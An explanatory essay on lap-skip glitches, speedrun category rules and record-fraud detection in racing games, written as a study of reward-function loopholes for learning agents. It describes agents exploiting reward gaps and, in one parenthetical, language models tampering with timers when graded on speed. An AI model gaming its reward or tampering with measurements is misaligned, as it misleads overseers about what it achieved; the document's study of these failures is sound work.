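Some faults affect when a lap starts rather than whether it counts. In a delayed lap count, the kart enters the finish region from the front or side instead of from behind. According to MKWii TAS Wiki's *Delayed lap count*, the player leaves the course sideways near the end of a lap so that the finish region stays active. The kart then passes the line on ground without checkpoints and turns into the finish region from beyond it. The usual conditions for adding a lap still apply.

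The next lap then begins with the kart already some way down the road, or facing backward and ready for an ultra. The preparation takes a long time, but that time counts toward the previous lap, so delayed counts help players who want the fastest single lap and rarely help over a whole race. They also make the timing less precise. The game normally estimates when, between two frames, the kart crossed the line, but its calculation assumes that the kart came from behind the line. When the kart comes from elsewhere, the lap time is accurate only to a whole frame, about 17 milliseconds.

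Other faults make the game register the kart in the wrong place on the course. The game counts a kart as inside a region if it lies between the region's two sides, in front of the back line and behind the front line. Where the boundary between two regions is slanted and their sides are otherwise parallel, the calculation can divide by zero. Some positions then pass the tests for both regions in a contradictory way, and a safety routine treats the kart as being on the boundary between them. Players call the affected areas ghost checkpoints. These areas can lie far outside the regions drawn on the map, and many extend without limit, so a kart far from the road can register as being on it.

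*Mario Kart 64* (1996) can misjudge a kart's position without any arithmetic error. *Submission #5243* (Weatherton, 2016) describes a tool-assisted run in which the kart hits a wall near the start of Choco Mountain and touches its top for one frame. The developers had assigned the top of that wall to the same part of the course as a tunnel exit a quarter of a lap further on, so the game credits the kart with that distance. The kart then flies backward past the finish line above the sloping wall, where the game doesn't remove a lap. After landing, it only has to drive forward over the line. Weatherton finished the three laps in 18.14 seconds.

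On Kalimari Desert, in the same game, the imbalance comes from the star, a power-up that makes a kart briefly invincible. A kart that drives counterclockwise through the train tunnel while using a star gains a lap as it passes the finish line, but loses it again if it drives back with the star still active. Weatherton steers into a seam in the tunnel that makes the kart tumble and lose its star, then drives back and keeps the lap.

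The lap counter can also fail. *Mario Kart Wii* stores it as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 and ends a normal race when it reaches 4. The game sets no lower limit, so a player who keeps driving laps backward can push the counter below −32,768, which wraps it to 32,767. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Mario Kart Wii glitches* cites a January 2021 video by Malleo about finishing a race by driving backward for two weeks, or about 37 seconds per lap. After the wrap, the first proper crossing of the line corrects the lap number on the screen, and the next one ends the race.

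Driving backward to wrap the lap counter can't produce a fast time, because the game's clock freezes after eight hours and 20 minutes (30,000 seconds). A player would have to undo more than one lap per second to reach the required 32,768 backward laps before then. Every lap finished after the freeze appears as 99:59.999. The programmers may never have thought about anyone driving that many laps backward, so the clock's limit may prevent these records only by accident.

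### Being rescued in the wrong place

In the *Mario Kart* games, Lakitu, a character on a cloud, returns fallen karts to the course, and the game has to choose where each kart reappears and update its progress to match. Players have found bugs in this process since the first game, *Super Mario Kart* (1992). On its Ghost Valley tracks, a player who drives backward and jumps past the finish line into the abyss skips a lap when Lakitu picks the kart up, according to The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario Kart*.

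*Mario Kart 64* has a similar fault on Frappe Snowland. The player triggers a checkpoint on a bridge and then drives into the snow, avoiding the checkpoints on the road. Lakitu puts the kart down behind the finish line, but the game doesn't remove a lap. The player drives over the line and repeats the trick. Weatherton completed the race this way in about 24 seconds.

In *Mario Kart Wii*, the ultra shortcut on Wario's Gold Mine relies on the game rescuing players who leave the track. According to Vice, players turned round at the start and drove off the track, and Lakitu, the character who rescues them, set them down behind the line. They reversed a few yards to reach a checkpoint, then turned and drove over the line. The lap took less than 15 seconds.

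A game can also respawn players who go the wrong way for too long, which should stop them from driving backward to a useful checkpoint. In a racing game based on the film *Cars*, runners exploit the delay before the respawn. The forum thread *Lap skip glitch?* tells them to reverse, stop, and reverse again. If they stop soon enough each time, the game doesn't respawn them, and they can travel a long way back. *[OLD] E-Brake Lap Glitches*, a guide to the same game, lists how far to reverse on each track. On Ornament Valley Circuit, for example, runners reverse to a large tire in the ground.

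Nintendo's *Mario Kart World* (2025) added another kind of teleport. Its Rewind feature lets a player racing offline rewind the race and resume from an earlier point. Within a week of the game's release, a player called Jopes had used it to set a lap time of 12.856 seconds. Lewis explains in *Mario Kart World's new Rewind feature can be used in Time Trials* that Jopes drove two laps in reverse and then rewound. The rewind carried the kart forward around the course, and the game counted a lap and gave the kart a head start on the next.

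The lap time is short because, as Nintendo Life's *Mario Kart World Rewind Lap Times* (2025) points out, rewinding is faster than driving. But undoing two backward laps should return the player to where they began, with no lap gained. The trick helps only with a single lap time, because driving backward first takes so long that it ruins the time for the whole race.

### Changing the scenery

A developer that learns of a false lap can change the lap rule or remove the route that players use to exploit it. Nintendo has often removed the route when reusing old tracks in later games. It changed the shape of the rock on Grumble Volcano in *Mario Kart 8* and removed the mushroom trampolines that players had used to reach the mountain on Mushroom Gorge in *Mario Kart 7*. These repairs are simple and don't affect other tracks, but they leave open any other route to the same fault.

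*Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* has a broader defence, which a runner in the forum thread *Oob Clip that might be used for a shortcut* compares to a tube around the whole track. Players can still clip through walls on most courses, but Lakitu carries them back if they go too far from the road. The same runner calls the game's checkpoints very restrictive and thinks Nintendo learned a lot from *Mario Kart Wii*. Like a kill zone, the tube works however the player got out of bounds, but it can't stop tricks that stay close to the road or use the rescue itself.

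### The Wuhu patch

*Mario Kart 7* (2011) let players skip much of the track Maka Wuhu by driving off it at a particular point. Pocket Gamer's *Nintendo refusing to fix track-hopping Mario Kart 7 glitch* explains that the game then put them back on the road much further along. Unlike an ultra, this skip doesn't require the player to go back over the line, because the game counts the kart's new position as valid.

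Nintendo at first declined to fix the glitch. In January 2012 it told a website that removing the shortcut would give owners of the original version an unfair advantage, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo has no plans to fix Mario Kart 7's Maka Wuhu glitch* (2012). Players who did not install a patch would still have the shortcut.

Four months later, on 15 May 2012, Nintendo got around this objection with an update that removed shortcuts from Wuhu Loop, Maka Wuhu and Bowser Castle 1 in online races only. Nintendo's *How to Install the Mario Kart 7 Update* says players had to install it to race online, so everyone in an online race followed the same rule. The update didn't change single-player or local races. *Nintendo Releases Mario Kart 7 Game Data Update* (Bray, 2012) adds that it didn't affect time trials, in which players drive alone against the clock. Old and new time-trial records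 therefore remained comparable, but players could still use the shortcuts to set new ones.

### Repeated repairs in Mario Kart World

*Mario Kart World* shows how hard it is to get rid of a fault in respawning, even now that Nintendo can patch a game every few months. Nintendo's *How to Update Mario Kart World* records that version 1.1.1, released on 17 June 2025, within two weeks of the game's release, corrected the return position of players who fell while gliding between two particular tracks. Version 1.6.0, of 30 March 2026, fixed a fault that returned players too far ahead after they fell while gliding on Rainbow Road. Three months later, version 1.7.0 fixed a fault that returned players very far ahead after they fell off "various courses".

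Version 1.8.0, of 9 September 2026, again fixed a fault that put players significantly further ahead on certain courses, according to Miketendo64's *Mario Kart World* (2025), a running list of the game's updates. Nintendo doesn't explain the cause, but the repeated entries suggest that it was correcting individual places as players found them, rather than a single error in the rule that chooses where a kart returns. A general check could compare the kart's progress before the fall with its progress after the rescue and reject any large gain. But some courses may have jumps and glides that legitimately carry a player far forward before a fall, so the designer would still have to decide how large a gain to allow.

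Some updates also changed how fast honest players could drive. *MKWorld Patch & Glitch Info*, a page that tracks the effect of updates on world records, reports that version 1.6.0 slightly altered how karts ride on rails, though Nintendo's notes for the version don't mention this. On Airship Fortress, the change seemed to make a trick that saved over a tenth of a second impossible. For 92 days nobody could repeat the trick, so players had to compete with a record set under easier conditions. Version 1.7.0 made it possible again. On Wario Stadium, the same change to rails made a difficult move more reliable and the existing record easier to beat.

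Changes to a game's general physics can affect every track. Version 1.2.0, released in July 2025, changed certain landings and made all the world records easier to beat. On DK Spaceport, which has many such landings, players gained about a second. Similarly, changing a simulator's general physics to fix a fault would alter the returns of every policy, including those that never used the fault.

After fixing a fault, a developer still has to decide what to do with results that players obtained earlier. Nintendo warned that it might remove time-trial recordings affected by the Rainbow Road respawn fault from its rankings without notice. It also seems to have removed some early *Mario Kart Wii* times, which players set by driving one lap and then waiting by the finish line in reverse. Siliconera's *The Mario Kart Wii leaderboard glitch in ghastly action* reported that these times were disappearing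 from the leaderboards.

Record keepers may keep such results in a separate list. On 7 December 2025, *MKWorld Patch & Glitch Info* listed a new *Mario Kart World* glitch in which players disconnected a controller to remove obstacles or change the timing of moving objects. On Crown City, they could also get cars to push them ahead of the start line before the race began. Nintendo released a fix on 15 December. The site moved the affected records on Crown City and Mario Bros. Circuit to a legacy section, where they no longer count as current.

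Later updates can also damage the recordings. VGC's *Mario Kart World gets a new free update adding eight new tracks* (2026) reports that version 1.9.0 added automatic replays of races and battles in November 2026. Some of these replays showed vehicles, item boxes and even parts of the course in the wrong place. Playing one could also stop the game's driving aids from working properly afterward. Nintendo fixed both faults on 4 December with version 1.9.1, but My Nintendo News' *Mario Kart World Version 1.9.1 available (patch notes)* (2026) notes that the display fix doesn't apply to replays saved in 1.9.0.

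## How do speedrunners decide which exploits are allowed?

Speedrunners write their own rules about exploits, and leaderboard moderators apply them to each submitted run. They almost never change a game's code to remove an exploit. When players can't agree on an exploit, they often split the leaderboard into one ranking that allows it and another that bans it. Runners may even reject a developer's fix. Hemmingsen notes that if they think an update makes the game worse, or makes old and new times impossible to compare, they require everyone to play an older version.

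### The second rulebook of Mario Kart Wii

Tool-assisted runs of *Mario Kart Wii* compete in three categories, each of which keeps all the previous category's bans and adds more. MKWii TAS Wiki's *Category rules* allow anything they don't explicitly forbid.

| | Unrestricted | No Ultra | No Glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the console run code of the player's choosing | Banned | Banned | Banned |
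| Lap underflow | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Ultra shortcut | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Delayed lap count | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Passing through a solid wall | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

No Ultra's central rule is that a kart must reach every key checkpoint in order before completing a lap. Nintendo presumably wanted its lap counter to enforce this too, but it checks only part of the condition. The players' rule fits in one sentence, and a program could apply it by keeping a list of the key checkpoints passed.

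The No Glitch rules require more judgment. A player may not use a wall to gain "significant height" without losing speed, or gain "large amounts" of speed from most sources other than gravity, but the rules give no figure for either. They also ban specific tricks on certain tracks, such as cutting across the lake on DS Desert Hills.

Both stricter categories also forbid players to start a timed lap with any advantage from a strategy that only a looser category allows. Otherwise, someone trying for the fastest single lap could use a banned trick on the previous lap and start the timed one with an advantage.

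Players ban lap underflow (driving backward until the lap counter wraps round) even in Unrestricted, their most permissive category. MKWii TAS Wiki reports the ban in its explanation of checkpoints, although the list of category rules doesn't name the trick. In theory, a player who had wrapped the counter could complete the third lap by driving back and forth over the line. The ban deprives nobody of a record, because the game's clock freezes long before the counter wraps.

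### Why "glitchless" is hard to define

Players could define a glitchless run as one that uses only what the developers intended, but they would usually have to infer those intentions because developers rarely publish them. Crash Team Ranking's *no major glitches ruleset* for the kart game *Crash Team Racing: Nitro-Fueled* generally treats a shortcut as intended if one of the game's own ghosts (recorded opponents) takes it, or if the developers placed rings or boxes there for another game mode. This is sensible evidence, but the developers may still have known about and liked a shortcut without rings.

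The line between glitches and skilled driving is also unclear, and experts on the same game draw it in different places. MKLeaderboards' *Rules*, which cover *Mario Kart Wii* times set by live players, let a player clip the wall while jumping a gap on Mushroom Gorge, but not ride along the wall. On N64 Bowser's Castle, the same rules count wall riding as normal driving. The tool-assisted No Glitch category, however, bans time-saving wall rides on every course. MKLeaderboards also has separate charts for a few tricks that fall between normal driving and the Unrestricted charts, including a hop over a rock on Grumble Volcano.

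Lists of banned tricks also have loopholes. In the forum thread *"No Skip" Category Rules*, a list for *Mario Kart Wii* forbids jumping up through a fence on DK's Jungle Parkway to skip a spiral. One player replied that a kart can also go over the fence without clipping through it, which the rule as written would allow. Another asked about a second shortcut on GBA Bowser Castle 3, but assumed the ban covered it because it was unintentional.

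### The debate over code and rules

In *A Practiced Practice*, Scully-Blaker (2014) tries to sort runs by distinguishing implicit rules, which players assume, from explicit rules, which are the code. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, players assume that the hero can't pass through doors. Under the explicit rules he usually can't, but a well-timed side hop gets him through one particular door and lets the player skip three dungeons.

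Scully-Blaker derives two kinds of run from this distinction. A finesse run resembles an extreme version of how an ideal player would play, and uses no "game-breaking" glitches. A deconstructive run uses glitches to skip scripted parts of the game. Scully-Blaker's example of a finesse run completed *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 58 seconds, even though the player took advantage of some design oversights. Scully-Blaker's example of a deconstructive run reached the end of *Super Mario 64* in 6 minutes 41 seconds without collecting any of the 120 stars.

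Ricksand (2021), in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, objects that these terms can't settle what belongs in a glitchless run. It is unclear what the average player assumes about a fantasy world, and *Ocarina of Time* has a dungeon where players must walk through walls that look solid. If the code is the only explicit rule, cheat codes should be legal, because the programmers put them there. Some common techniques fit neither kind of run. For example, a player may kill Link on purpose because the game revives him closer to the next goal. An ideal player wouldn't do that, but it isn't a glitch, since dying and reviving work as the designers intended.

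Hemmingsen, who treats code as the physics of the game, argues that runners ban cheat codes because programmers intended players to use them, so using one subverts nothing. Skill can't explain the ban, because runners of *Ocarina of Time* accept a glitch that makes Link practically invincible, while runners of *Grand Theft Auto IV* may not dial a secret phone number to restore their health. On this view, runners rank subverting the programmers' intentions first, shared knowledge of the game second, and skill third.

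Runners ban cheat codes because the developers intended them, but a glitchless category bans glitches because the developers didn't. Hemmingsen resolves this apparent inconsistency by arguing that "glitchless" categories exclude only selected glitches, usually to keep challenges that runners enjoy. The role-playing game *Morrowind* has almost 450 quests, yet the record in its "No Major Glitches" category was under five minutes. Hemmingsen compares such categories to breaststroke, which swimmers kept as a separate event after the faster front crawl appeared. *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* runners similarly opened a category without the glitch that had slashed their any% record, and kept competing in the original one.

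Ricksand wants a firmer basis for these rules than enjoyment or agreement. The *Ocarina of Time* community voted on its glitchless list, and if a rule rests only on agreement, the same run can be void or a world record depending on when the player performs it. Ricksand separates glitches, in which the mechanic itself is unintended, from exploits, in which an intended mechanic has an unintended result. Ricksand proposes judging a technique by whether it contradicts what is true of the game's fictional world. Bombs push people away in Link's world, so the test would allow a player to use an explosion to lengthen a jump.

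Ricksand concedes that the test doesn't apply to abstract games and that fans could argue a glitch is really magic. The test would also disqualify many existing runs, which Ricksand accepts for the sake of consistency.

A test of what is physically possible in the fiction also fails to explain what is wrong with lap skips. In the world of *Mario Kart*, it is possible to drive around the rock on Grumble Volcano, as players did in the first ultra. The fault is that the game counts the trip as a lap, and to object to that, players have to appeal to what a race is for. Hemmingsen's account also describes the kart rulebooks better, since no fact about the fictional world explains why a player may ride the walls of one track but not those of another.

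### A split leaderboard in Crash Team Racing

Players of *Crash Team Racing: Nitro-Fueled*, a remake by the studio Beenox, found new skips faster than Beenox could remove them. DBLTAP's *Crash Team Racing* describes one that cut 80 to 90% of a track and brought lap times down to 12 seconds. Another worked on every track whose starting line hung over a pit. Beenox patched some of the skips but didn't reset the game's own leaderboards, so the times players had set with those skips remained.

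The argument for a separate category was that the skips removed what made the game worth racing. DBLTAP complained that the starting-line skip was much faster than any other way of playing and cut out most of the interesting parts of a run. In late July 2020, players began discussing a second category for the record site Crash Team Ranking, which became No Major Glitches. It bans skipping a huge part of the track, respawning further ahead, and most "speedghosts", which manipulate the game to reach speeds that conventional driving can't.

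The arguments against a wider ban were mostly practical. Crash Team Ranking allowed five shortcuts that the developers may not have intended, because banning them would have caused more problems than it solved. It also allowed some off-road uses of a speed technique called polswid, because moderators couldn't enforce a ban on uses they couldn't always detect. Other tricks stayed legal because they saved little time.

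Crash Team Ranking's *v1.9.0* site update let players keep using every skip and technique in the standard category, which kept all its existing times. A separate category banned those skips and techniques, and its times also counted in the standard one. But the two categories weren't treated equally, because the stricter one got no overall rankings of its own.

Four years after creating No Major Glitches, Crash Team Ranking added a stricter, glitchless category. It had rejected the idea earlier because players didn't yet know enough about the glitches. The *glitchless ruleset* bans certain speedghosts because they are so powerful or inconsistent that a whole track would depend on them, which is a judgment about what makes a good race. It also bans any use of one rock on Coco Park to prevent a "legal loophole". If moderators can't tell whether a run used polswid, they place it in No Major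 Glitches, where the time is still valid.

### Rulings after the run

Moderators often discover that a rule is incomplete only when someone submits a run it doesn't cover. A *Mario Kart Wii* moderator, charlocharlie, found that one leaderboard's rules didn't mention team mode and accepted runs that used it because they were "technically not against the rules". In *Clarification of rules, want input*, charlocharlie then listed the settings the rules had overlooked and asked players for their views. Accepting the existing runs protects players who relied on the old wording, while clarifying the rules fixes the omission for later runs. Similarly, *Rules*, a document for *Mario Kart Wii* time trials, applies only from its official date and suggests that earlier times will probably stand.

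Votes don't always settle the question. When a poll on whether to separate two game modes split *Crash Team Racing* players, the moderators of the game's speedrun.com board decided to merge the modes, as they explained in *Leaderboard merging*.

### Could a fixed reward work this way?

This system works because players publish their exploits, and moderators share a sense of the game's point and can rule on a run after it ends. A reward function that stays fixed throughout training provides none of these conditions.

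Speedrunners publish because they want other players to recognize their records. According to MKWii TAS Wiki, Ridley announced the first ultra on a message board and offered other players the recording. Anyone who submits a tool-assisted record must include the list of inputs. An agent collects its reward whether or not anybody learns how it earned it. The designer can record every attempt, but somebody still has to watch the recordings or write a program to search them. A sudden jump in the return is a useful warning, but it could also mean the agent has learned to take a difficult corner.

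People who share a sense of what the rules are for can handle cases the rules missed. The player who asked about GBA Bowser Castle 3 could extend the ban to an unlisted shortcut because the reason for the ban was clear. A reward function doesn't include the reasons behind it. It returns a number for every situation, including those the designer never imagined, and the agent learns from that number. Like the *Mario Kart Wii* rulebook, it in effect allows everything it doesn't penalize, but there is no moderator to notice a gap.

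Speedrunners can rule on an exploit after someone has used it because a leaderboard only ranks runs. If a moderator moves a run to another category months later, the ranking is the same as if the run had always been there. Training uses the reward to change the policy, so by the time a designer corrects the reward, the agent has already learned from the mistake. A designer who has kept detailed recordings can rescore them under a better rule and train on the new scores, but then the reward is no longer fixed.

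A single reward also can't reproduce a split leaderboard. Players can rank runs with and without ultra shortcuts separately, so they never have to decide how many seconds of normal driving an ultra shortcut is worth. The return adds everything into one number, so the designer has to decide in advance how much a skip counts against a completed lap. Suppose a lap earns 10 points and skipping a checkpoint subtracts 5. If a proper lap takes 40 seconds and a lap with the skip takes 10, proper driving earns 15 points a minute and skipping earns 30, so the agent does better by skipping on every lap. To make skipping unprofitable at these lap times, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 7.5 points or give nothing for a lap with a missing checkpoint.

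## How is a submitted record checked?

Moderators have to find out whether the player really drove the submitted run. They can check whether the unmodified game could have produced the result, whether replaying the player's stored inputs in the game gives the same result, and whether a person could have made those inputs while the game ran at normal speed. In 2021, *Trackmania* players learned that a record can pass the first two checks and still be fraudulent.

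The first and easiest test is whether the submitted time is physically possible. If the shortest legal route is 3,000 metres long and no car exceeds 100 metres per second, nobody can finish in under 30 seconds. But a cheat can pass this test by submitting a time only slightly better than the old record.

### Running the inputs again

Replay validation means running a record's stored inputs through the game again to see whether they give the same result. It requires deterministic physics, in which the same state and the same input always lead to the same next state. If s_t is the state of the game at step t and a_t is the player's input, then

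s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

where T stands for the game's code. Everyone starts from the same s₀, so the first input determines s₁, the second determines s₂, and the list of inputs determines the whole run. At 100 steps per second, a one-minute run is a list of 6,000 inputs.

A player who edits the finishing time in the file gains nothing, because the re-run gives the true time. Making the car faster does not help either, because on the moderators' unmodified copy of the game it would reach each corner later, turn in at the wrong places and probably hit a wall.

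An honest record can also fail the test if something besides the inputs affects the run. Two processors may round a number differently in its last digit, and the difference can grow until it decides whether a car touches a barrier. Random events need a stored starting value to replay the same way, and an update to the physics can make every older recording fail. The computer's clock can also affect a run. *All Proof of Work But No Proof of Play* (Tirmazi, 2025) defines a game so that T also takes the system time. A validator for such a game would need the clock readings as well as the inputs.

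The older *Trackmania* games avoid these problems. According to *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, the games' replay files contain only inputs and their physics is fully deterministic. The thread announces a tool for building tool-assisted runs in these games, and such a run passes replay validation just as a live run does. A successful re-run proves that the inputs give the claimed time, but it doesn't show whether someone drove the run live or built it with a tool.

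### Slow motion in Trackmania

Some players used this gap to drive in slow motion. If a game computes 100 steps for each second of game time, then at half speed it computes only 50 steps per real second, but each step still moves the car forward by 0.01 seconds of game time. The replay file is the same as if someone with very quick hands had driven at full speed, and it plays back at full speed. But the driver had twice as long to judge every corner, and a reaction that took 0.2 real seconds used only 0.1 seconds of game time.

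The programmer donadigo had written a tool that extracts inputs from Trackmania replay files. Early in 2021, someone asked donadigo to use it on a run by Riolu, the game's biggest streamer. The steering looked so jittery that the tool seemed to be broken, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games*, but tests found nothing wrong with it. donadigo and the YouTuber Wirtual then spent months investigating.

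Investigators of suspected cheating in TrackMania used a script to check replays for twitchy steering. The replays came from TrackMania Exchange, where players upload their records. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, the investigators counted spikes in the input per second, which are roughly clicks. GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?* explains that they also tried to establish how quickly the best players can tap left and right on a keyboard, a controller or a steering wheel. Much quicker inputs suggested that someone had slowed the game. For example, if the game runs at 40% speed, a driver who taps eight times per real second reaches 20 taps per second of game time.

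Wirtual and donadigo used the script to decide which players to examine and didn't treat its results as proof. A script that wrongly flags one in a thousand honest replays would flag 20 out of 20,000. GGRecon reports that the investigators dismissed some flagged players as false positives and had too few replays to judge others. The two also hadn't studied how hardware or software delays might affect the readings.

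Comparing each suspect's offline records with their own livestreams gave better evidence. Riolu's offline records contained far more rapid steering than Riolu's livestreams. A player can't easily hide slow motion on a livestream, because viewers would see the car moving slowly and live footage can't be sped up to disguise it. A naturally twitchy style also doesn't explain the difference well, though a player might have used different equipment on stream.

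A top player called Techno then admitted in messages to Wirtual to running the game at 40 to 80% speed, according to PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers*. Techno wrote that Riolu kept beating Techno's records and that, without enough evidence against Riolu, the only way to compete was to use the same methods. Other players also confessed, which gave the investigators known examples of slowed runs to compare with the rest.

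In a report published on 20 May 2021, the investigators accused seven players. Riolu had not responded to the allegations when Rock Paper Shotgun covered them. Riolu's team, Nordavind, ended the partnership on 24 May. Nordavind's player coordinator told Koornstra (2021), in *Nordavind's Bergie*, that the evidence had convinced the team, which had worked with the game's developer, Nadeo.

GGRecon argues that the accused players were good enough to set fast times honestly, and that slow motion mainly saved them hours of failed attempts. If so, checking whether their times were possible could not have caught them.

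In July, Nadeo announced the results of its own scan. According to PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters*, it had checked 400,000 records set in *Trackmania United Forever* over 15 years, and ten accounts held most of the cheated ones. Studio head Florent Castelnérac said more than 99% of the records were fair, which means fewer than 4,000 were cheated. But that figure depends on what the scan could detect. A record set by a player who slowed the game to 90% speed and steered smoothly may well have counted as fair.

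Nobody outside Nadeo can check the figure, because Castelnérac kept the detection method secret. Secrecy makes detection harder to evade. If players knew that the limit was, say, 15 taps per second, someone running the game at 40% speed could avoid detection by staying below six taps per real second.

Wirtual favoured collecting more evidence during the run. The Competition Patch, an add-on for *Trackmania*, records which programs inject code into the game and stores its own data about each replay to detect changes in game speed. Wirtual called this a middle ground between demanding live footage of every record and accepting every replay without proof.

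### Dream's luck

In some games, moderators can't check a run just by replaying the player's inputs. Luck decides much of a *Minecraft* speedrun, and the game starts its random-number generators partly from the computer's clock, measured in nanoseconds, so the same key presses can bring different luck. When moderators doubted a run by the YouTuber Dream, they asked how likely its results were in an unmodified game.

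To finish, a runner needs up to 12 items called eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, and each trade has about a 4.7% chance of giving pearls. Monsters called blazes drop a rod half the time. Over six consecutive livestreams in October 2020, Dream got pearls in 42 of 262 trades, when about 12 would be normal, and rods from 211 of 305 blazes, when about 153 would be normal.

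Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) starts with the binomial distribution. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least k successes is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tries succeed. This gives 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods. Multiplied together, they give odds of about 1 in 20 sextillion (a 2 followed by 22 zeros).

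That figure is unfair to Dream, because people looked at these streams precisely because they seemed lucky. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads. The moderators therefore assumed that a malicious investigator had picked the most damning data at every stage, and corrected for it:

| Assumption added | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
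| The investigator stopped counting at the worst moment for Dream | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| The investigator chose the luckiest of the 66 unbroken sequences in Dream's 11 streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | No change |
| The investigator chose the luckiest of 1,000 runners | 1 in 1.2 million | No change |

The rods didn't need the last two corrections, because the moderators examined them only after the pearls had raised suspicion.

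The moderators combined the two results using Fisher's method. If the product of two such probabilities is q, the chance of a product that small or smaller is q(1 − ln q). Here q is about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The moderators then multiplied by 90, because an investigator with ten kinds of luck to choose from could have picked 10 × 9 ordered pairs. The final probability was about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

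The figure of 1 in 7.5 trillion is an upper limit on the chance that any honest runner in the community would ever look as lucky as Dream did, not the probability that he was innocent. But to conclude that someone had modified the game, a reader only has to find that likelier than a coincidence with those odds.

The calculation also assumes that the game's random numbers work properly. The moderators read the code and found nothing that could reset the generator behind the trades during play. The game makes a new generator for every blaze, so a single bug could hardly have improved luck with both the trades and the blazes. Other top runners of the same game had much lower rates.

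### The dispute over the odds

Dream denied cheating and hired an anonymous astrophysicist to write a critique. The moderators rejected the critique, according to Smith's *Dream's report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*. Readers argued over the mathematics in the comments on *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), a blog post by the statistician Gelman, who said he hadn't examined the case himself.

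Much of the argument was about whether the runner's decisions to stop trading biased the count. A runner stops after getting enough pearls, so a successful series of trades always ends with a lucky one. One commenter answered that this bias disappears when the moderators pool all the runs, because the next run continues the same sequence of independent trades, like someone who resumes tossing a coin after a break. Only the decision to stop for good can bias the total, and the moderators had corrected for that. Another commenter put the critique's own estimate at 1 in 10 million, which would still be very hard to explain by luck.

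Supporters of the accusation also used some weak evidence. Defector's *Let's Dive Into This Minecraft YouTuber Speedrunning Drama* mentions a Reddit user who ran 1.7 billion simulations without matching either of Dream's totals. If the odds of matching the pearls were 1 in 177 billion, that many simulations would have only about a 1% chance of matching them even once. The lack of a match shows that the odds are probably longer than 1 in 500 million, but it can't confirm odds close to the moderators' figures.

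Dream offered the moderators files from the runs, but they declined to examine them. Defector notes that *Minecraft*'s files are easy to alter, so files handed over later that showed no cheating would have proved little. Gelman suggested another speedrun under controlled conditions, which would have produced new data that neither side had selected.

In May 2021, Dream admitted that a modification had raised the drop rates, according to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*. Dream said this was an accident and that a developer had added changes meant for challenge videos to software on Dream's computer. The moderators had concluded that someone modified the game in order to manipulate the rates, but the statistics can't show whether the change was deliberate, because an accidental one would produce the same counts.

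### Game time and real time

Speedrunners use two kinds of clock. Real time is what a stopwatch next to the screen would show, while game time is what the game itself counts. If a game runs at a fraction r of its normal speed, then

game time = r × real time

so a 40-second record driven at half speed takes 80 real seconds. Game time is often fairer to honest players, since a slow computer doesn't make their times worse. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal slow motion.

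Timing runs in real time helps only if the player can't interfere with the clock. Tirmazi describes a fraud called timestamp skew, in which the player slows the game's timers, or the system timers they depend on, and later speeds up the recording. A stopwatch program on the same computer may slow down too, and then looks correct in the finished video. (Language models graded on the speed of their programs have tampered with timers as well.)

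A trustworthy clock therefore has to run on a machine that the player doesn't control. A server could send a start signal and note when the finished run arrives. If a 40-second record takes 80 seconds to arrive, the player may have slowed the game. But the player could drive the track in slow motion beforehand and then have a program repeat the inputs at full speed while the server's clock runs. If the game's physics are deterministic, the repeated inputs produce the same run.

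Tirmazi considers moving the entire game to a server, so that the player only sends key presses and receives pictures. The player then can't change the game or its clock. The server can also hide a digital signature in a few pixels of each picture, which prevents the player from passing off altered footage as a genuine run. This works only if the player never sees the secret signing key. Tirmazi found no secure method for games that run on the player's own computer, where the player controls the program, its memory, its timers and the keyboard.

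Even running the game on a server doesn't reveal who pressed the keys. Tirmazi recorded a person playing a small platform game and edited out the moments when the player walked the wrong way. Nothing in the edited inputs distinguished them from those of a second honest run in which the player took the right path at once. Tirmazi also considered the time between key presses, but found no reason a program trained on honest runs couldn't imitate it.

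### Outcomes and process

Moderators check the outcome when they look at a finishing time or count lucky drops, and the process when they look at how the player steered or how fast the game ran. These checks catch different frauds:

| Fraud | Is the result possible? | Do the inputs reproduce it? | Could a person have made them at normal speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the finishing time | Catches only absurd times | Catches it | No help |
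| Changing the car's speed or the odds of a lucky drop | Catches large changes | Catches it if the game is deterministic | No help |
| Driving in slow motion | No help | No help | Catches unusually fast steering |
| Having a program press the keys | No help | No help | Catches a careless program |

Dream could have pressed every key live and at normal speed, so analyzing his inputs would not have revealed the altered drop rates. The *Trackmania* runs played at reduced game speed had believable times that the game reproduced exactly, so re-running them more often would not have revealed the slowdown.

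A reward designer can use replay validation with little change. Re-running an agent's actions in a clean copy of the simulator would show whether the agent had altered its car or its score. The test for human inputs transfers less well because a simulator often waits for the agent to choose each action, which is like letting it drive in slow motion. Such an agent may steer in ways no person could unless the designer limits how quickly it can change direction.

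None of these checks rejects a loophole. An ultra shortcut driven live on an unmodified console passes all three. Similarly, an agent that shuttles back and forth over the finish line collects the same reward when the designer replays its actions.

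## What happens when an agent is paid at every checkpoint?

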